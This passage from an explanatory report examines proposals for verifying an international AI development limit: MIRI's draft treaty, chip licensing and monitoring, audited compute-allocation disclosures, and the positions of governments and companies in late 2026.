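The draft offers a dangerous way around that deadlock. A single state may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" of a serious violation. It should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The drafters spell this out because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had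 no nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that China or the United States, both of which do, would accept the bombing of its own data centres because a treaty required it.

Existing institutions respond far more slowly. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 over attacks in March 2017. It took that long even though investigators needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court.

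Harack and colleagues consider chips that need a regular digital licence to keep working. A state that broke or left the agreement would stop receiving licences, but this would give whoever issued the licences power over the state's economy. Several countries could share control, for example by each holding one of five keys. If a licence needed all five, any one country could veto it, and an attack that destroyed one key would end all future licences. Alternatively, states could place some of their chips in neutral countries and lose access to them if they left the agreement.

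### How would the agreement treat countries that stay out?

MIRI's draft agreement uses access to AI chips as an incentive to join. Members could buy chips under monitoring, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval even between members, because a country could build factories as a member and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. MIRI expects that the United States and China together could persuade almost every other country to join.

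If persuasion failed, the draft would allow Protective Actions against non-members too. It justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter, but international lawyers disagree about whether that right covers an attack on a threat that is still developing.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The drafters cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent, since the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. Without a similar arrangement, the register of new chips would not cover the most important place they are made.

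Plan A gives other countries a better reason to cooperate, because their companies could catch up with the leaders instead of stopping far behind them. But inspectors would have to watch a larger number of advanced developers. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a third-party summary, the plan would track 98.5% of chips. If that share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 300,000 would go untracked, enough for 30 clusters of 10,000.

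### What could start at once, and what would take years?

Governments could begin with shutdowns, chip counts and cameras, which need only access to the data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes going further by stationing human auditors throughout each leading AI company, and argues that they could easily detect banned training runs or research. This is plausible for a company that cooperates, but the auditors would learn most of its secrets, and they could not detect a project that the government ran elsewhere.

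An agreement that began this way would keep many data centres switched off, so David (in Somerville) argues that having better tools nearly ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. The table shows how soon different authors think various checks could work.

| Check | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, shutdown | Now | Hosts let inspectors in |
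| Auditors throughout AI companies (AI Frontiers) | Now | Companies open up completely |
| Recorders and other devices outside the chips (Harack and colleagues) | Perhaps several months | A focused effort, and devices simple enough for both sides to check |
| Monitoring technology for Plan A (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*) | One to two years | About ten years remain before states could gather computing power that nobody can track |
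| Rules on data-centre computing in general (Harack and colleagues) | A few years; yes after five | Serious effort and political will |
| New functions inside AI chips (Harack and colleagues) | Several years | New chips replace old ones, and rivals trust them |

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard problem, in which developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces use AI for secret work, and an agreement might have to cover that work. They are more optimistic about how much effort would go into solving it. Their scheme needs a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. They call its feasibility a "major crux" and know of no public solution to some of the security problems.

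These estimates are expert judgements, and they are not independent. Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, also contributed to the Oxford Martin report. The five-year effort has not really begun, either. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding. If the effort started in January 2027, it would end in December 2031. IFP, an American think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and that in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If either is right, the general tools could arrive too late for the period that most worries their designers, leaving governments to rely on simpler checks.

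Panda recommends doing the technical work now even if an agreement seems politically unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* cites as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had gone unratified since 1974, partly because the United States doubted it could verify Soviet compliance. After the experiment the two governments agreed on new measurement rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test recorders and reruns at one ordinary data centre, without either government first accepting a limit.

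### Could companies begin by publishing how they use their chips?

Audited reports on how companies use their computing power are one first step that needs no treaty. Lifland proposed these reports in November 2026, and the AI Futures Project calls them verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors, but has only medium confidence in the argument.

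Dean and Larsen describe how this would work:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, it also logs the code and data. For inference, it logs the model and the number of tokens, and keeps a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI programs then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company estimates how much computing power sat idle.
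3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not making AI more capable.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

Their example of a company that has not slowed down looks like this:

| Use | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
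| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows make up the 66% that Dean and Larsen would cut to 20%. That share includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define, so a company would have room to relabel its research.

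The random sample would reliably catch only large-scale relabelling. If a tenth of the computing power in the "other" category really went into making AI more capable, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it were a hundredth, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would also need to look at the projects themselves, because the company writes the descriptions.

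Dean and Larsen expect stronger audits to have an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a reported 20% could really be 26%. Governments could still tell that the company had slowed down from 66%. But the 6% is an estimate, and computing power that auditors can't see is one of the main threats to that accuracy. A company might rent chips elsewhere or benefit from another firm's research.

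False reports would also need consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires of leading AI companies, then moving to financial reports or new regulation with heavier penalties.

These disclosures would give companies and auditors practice in keeping the records that an international agreement would need. They would do less to reassure a foreign government, which would have to trust an auditor it had not chosen and would learn nothing about secret state projects.

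### Where did governments and companies stand in late 2026?

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatures by IFP's count. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP thinks some preparation is justified but warns that "pacing" is vague. Under IFP's own definition, governments would act only if automated research passed a danger threshold, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. MIRI wants to stop that progress altogether.

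In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The evaluators would give the US government some of the access that international inspectors would need under a treaty. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

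The Trump administration has mostly concentrated on growth. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists its priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. In November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A limit that inspectors verified in both countries could satisfy his condition about China, but it would put foreign inspectors in American data centres, which would be a very robust form of the regulation he said he opposes.

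China's government says it favours international cooperation on AI. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and published an action plan for global governance, but neither included a cap on training. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, which IFP wants them to use to prepare verification measures. Cankaya found an emerging AI safety community in mainland China, but essentially no community working on verification for a treaty.

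Other governments have called for oversight without agreeing on limits. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. None of these initiatives would give an inspector the right to enter a data centre.

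### Why do some people reject limits or doubt a deal?

One objection is that a slowdown would delay benefits such as new medicines and faster economic growth. IFP takes this seriously and also worries that governments could misuse a new regulatory system. Its plan would move computing power from risky research to applications and safety work, which might preserve much of the benefit. MIRI accepts that its halt would give up useful AI, cost industry money, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It considers these drawbacks less serious than the danger of extinction or of a few people controlling superintelligent AI. Someone who thinks those outcomes very unlikely has little reason to support the halt.

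Others want the United States to stay ahead. IFP recommends talking with China while tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give Washington more time and leverage. Trying to stay ahead can conflict with reaching an agreement. Stricter controls may slow China's developers, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which inspectors would find harder to monitor than a few foreign suppliers. A government that is falling behind may also suspect that a proposed limit would lock in its rival's lead.

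Distrust is a problem even for governments that want an agreement. MIRI expects each country to assume the other is hiding chips. It also says neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to accept a halt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, predicts that Plan A would fail by its own standards and argues that attempting it would destroy things worth keeping.

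Supporters reply that political positions can change quickly, while technical preparation takes longer. MIRI therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. It also warns against waiting too long, because more chips will be in circulation and governments may build secret sites once they see AI as decisive for their power.
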